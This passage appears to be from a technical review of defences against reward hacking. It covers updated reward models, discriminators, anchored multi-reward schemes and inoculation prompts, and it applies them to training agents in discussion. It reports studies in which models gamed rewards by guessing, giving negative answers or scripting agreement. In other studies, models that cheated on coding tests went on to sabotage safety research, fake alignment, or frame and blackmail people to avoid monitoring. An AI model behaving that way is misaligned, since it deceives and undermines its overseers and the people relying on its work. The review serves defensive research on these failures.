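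Agents can search for a fixed reward model's weaknesses throughout a training run. Hong and colleagues tried to fix these weaknesses by updating the reward model at every step. They used a rule-based checker that compares a response's final answer with a reference answer. The checker is right 96% of the time when it accepts an answer, but it recognises only 63% of correct answers because it cannot read some formats.

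At each step, the method picks a response that the checker accepts. An assistant model rewrites it to reach a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer is wrong. The reward model then learns to score the original response above the rewritten one. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of maths problems.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.9% | 38.5% |
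| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Reward model updated during the run | 58.0% | 42.7% |

(Hong and colleagues give the Qwen average for the fixed reward model as 38.9%, but their five separate scores average 29.2%.)

The fixed reward model was 89.4% accurate on a separate test before training began. The updated one stayed at around 89.7% on the same test throughout the run, so test accuracy barely differed between a reward model that the policy could exploit and one that it could not.

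Updating the reward model improved on the checker alone by only about half a percentage point, and it needed the same reference answers. In discussion training, a developer could use this method on anchor questions and hope that the judge becomes harder to fool on the rest. Updating the judge on the agents' own conclusions instead could teach it to accept their mistakes.

A different kind of update does not need correct answers. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to accompany a melody with chords in real time. Their reward included scores for how well the chords fitted the melody, and the model learned to repeat a few simple chords that fitted almost anything.

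To counter this, they trained a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the model's chords from those in human-written music. The model received an extra reward of −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the chords are human-written. A discriminator that improves too quickly gives the model nothing to learn from, so after an initial period they updated it only when the average extra reward was above 1, equivalent to a D of about 0.63.

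They measured harmony as the share of time that the melody's note belonged to the chord, and diversity as the effective number of different chord patterns. They tested the model on fixed melodies and with a second model that improvised a melody in response to the chords.

| Training | Harmony, fixed melody | Diversity, fixed melody | Harmony, model partner | Diversity, model partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
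| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.650 | 18.1 |
| Coherence reward | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.540 | 5.7 |
| Coherence reward and discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.648 | 12.9 |

The runs with and without the discriminator both included a KL penalty and a bonus for varied output, but these alone did not prevent the repetition. The discriminator had a similar effect when the researchers switched to a variant of GRPO. Its weight had to be balanced against the other rewards, since doubling it reduced harmony on fixed melodies to 0.456. When the researchers removed the rules against silence, repetition and invalid sequences, the model exploited the remaining rewards by producing malformed chords.

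The version trained only by imitation scored highest on both measures when its partner was a model. Wu and colleagues think this partner had learned to accommodate it. When twelve musicians played with the systems, the imitation-only version produced the lowest harmony and the discriminator version the highest. Agents in discussion training may likewise look better with partners that accommodate them than with people.

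A discriminator trained on human discussions might recognise six paraphrases of "the bridge is safe" as unnatural. It would be less likely to flag a varied, lifelike discussion that reached a false conclusion. If it were trained on discussions between untrained agents instead, it would also learn to treat their easy agreement as normal.

### Adding rewards together

A developer might hope that several imperfect rewards will check one another. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, show that combining them can create a new problem, even when each reward measures something worthwhile. By their definition, a combined reward exhibits multi-reward hacking if, for every policy π_f that maximises it, there is another policy π such that

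J_f(π_f) > J_f(π) and J*(π_f) < J*(π),

where J_f is the average combined reward and J* is the average true reward.

Li and colleagues' main result concerns a reward that is hard to earn, such as correctness, and an easier one, such as brevity. Suppose a model can either guess, which always gives a brief answer and is right 10% of the time, or work the problem out, which is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If the two rewards are added, guessing scores higher on average, with 1.10 against 1.01. In a simplified mathematical model of GRPO, they prove that training then converges on the easy behaviour (here, guessing) from any starting point. The result holds for every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning either one alone.

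Experiments with real models gave similar results. Qwen3-4B trained only on correctness solved 63.4% of held-out maths problems within four attempts. When Li and colleagues added an equal reward for responses of fewer than 200 tokens, the figure fell to 22.0%, and the average response shrank to nine tokens. Rewarding only responses that were both correct and brief gave 21.9%.

Giving the easy reward a smaller weight did not reliably prevent reward hacking. In another test, a smaller Qwen model earned an extra reward for negative answers, which are rarely correct. Even when the extra reward had a weight of 0.1, the model ended up giving negative answers almost every time. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which helps explain this result. If no response in a group of eight is correct and one has a negative answer, that response receives an advantage of +2.65 whether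 the extra reward is 1 or 0.1.

Li and colleagues instead make one reward, the *anchor*, a condition for the rest:

R = R_anchor · (1 + Σ λ_k R_k) / (1 + Σ λ_k).

Each λ_k is the weight of an extra reward. With a single extra reward, for brevity, and a weight of 1, a correct response earns 0.5 if it is not brief and 1 if it is, and a wrong response earns nothing. After training with this reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58.1% of the problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

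Agreement, coherence and criticism are difficult to reward together because all three can be easy to earn. Suppose an honest discussion scores 0.58 for agreement, 0.80 for coherence and 0.60 for criticism, a total of 1.98. The agents could instead follow a script in which one raises a generic objection, another thanks it and adds a sentence, and they all give the default answer. If the script scores 1, 1 and 0.8, the total is 2.8, but the objection has not made the agreement more trustworthy. The theorem does not cover three graded rewards in a discussion, but the incentive is similar.

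Using one of the three qualities as the anchor would not help, because the script scores well on all of them. On questions with known answers, the developer could use correctness as the anchor. With weights of 1, a correct discussion would score 0.25 with none of the three qualities and 1 with all of them. A good criticism would still get no credit if the group failed to correct its answer.

Li and colleagues also choose an anchor automatically. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and select the reward that moves the policy least, because gaming often requires behaviour that was rare before training. In their experiments, this always selected correctness. The procedure could wrongly select the agreement reward if agents already defer, because moving easy agreement from 20% to 100% of discussions takes a KL divergence of only 1.6, compared with 9.2 for the rare exploit. They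 acknowledge that a small movement does not guarantee a good reward, and their method assumes that one reward deserves priority.

### When gaming affects other behaviour

Gaming the reward can also change how a model behaves outside the task. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), who trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. Models that learned to cheat on the tests also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. The most reliable remedy was an *inoculation prompt*, an instruction during training that presents cheating as acceptable. The models still cheated, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

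Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and told it about the available exploits. They measured misbehaviour in other settings, including scenarios where the model could frame a colleague or blackmail someone to avoid monitoring. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. With an inoculation prompt, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

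Inoculation has not worked in every test. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. They also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as acceptable. The model then spoke more favourably of cheating, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than before, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. So a model's stated attitude to cheating is a poor guide to how cheating will affect it.

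An inoculated model may also misbehave only in particular situations. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on bad examples with inoculation prompts. The models behaved well on standard tests but misbehaved when given a prompt that resembled the one used in training, even one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the examples came from the model itself or included reasoning, but did not disappear.

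Mixing in good examples hid misbehaviour in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture that contained 20% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when asked to format its answer as a Python string. A developer who finds gaming in discussion training should therefore test the model both on ordinary prompts and in settings that resemble the training discussions.

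None of these experiments trained agents in discussion. Agents that learn to agree too easily may not develop the same wider problems, because they may not associate agreement with cheating. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* is the closest comparison. It includes a medical conversation task that partly rewards a model for telling people what they want to hear. It compares inoculation prompts with penalties for detected gaming, and its best interventions performed about as well as training without an exploitable reward.

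In discussion training, a developer might use an inoculation prompt to tell the agents that the exercise rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. This could limit the damage from gaming that the developer cannot prevent, but it would also encourage the agents to agree without thinking during training meant to improve their reasoning.

The table below compares the defences.

| Defence | Failure it addresses | Cost or requirement | Kind of evidence |
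|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Exploits that were rare before training | Limits useful learning too, and does little about existing habits | Theory and single-model training |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | Small changes that add up over many turns | An extra network, and an estimate of how well the proxy tracks the truth | Theorem, simulations and single-response training |
| Early stopping | Gaming that appears late in a run | Enough anchor questions to detect the peak | Accuracy curves from single-model training |
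| Several judges | Tricks that fool only some judges | More computation, and judges with different errors | Theory, single-model training and selection without training |
| Updated reward model | Weaknesses of a fixed reward model | Reference answers and a reliable checker | Single-model maths training |
| Discriminator | Repetitive or unnatural output | Good examples, and careful timing of updates | Music training, tested with a model partner and with people |
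| Anchor reward as a condition | Easy rewards that crowd out a hard one | One reward that deserves priority | Proof for a simplified case and single-model training |
| Inoculation prompt | Wider misbehaviour after gaming | Gaming continues, and some misbehaviour may remain hidden | Single-model training, with mixed replications |
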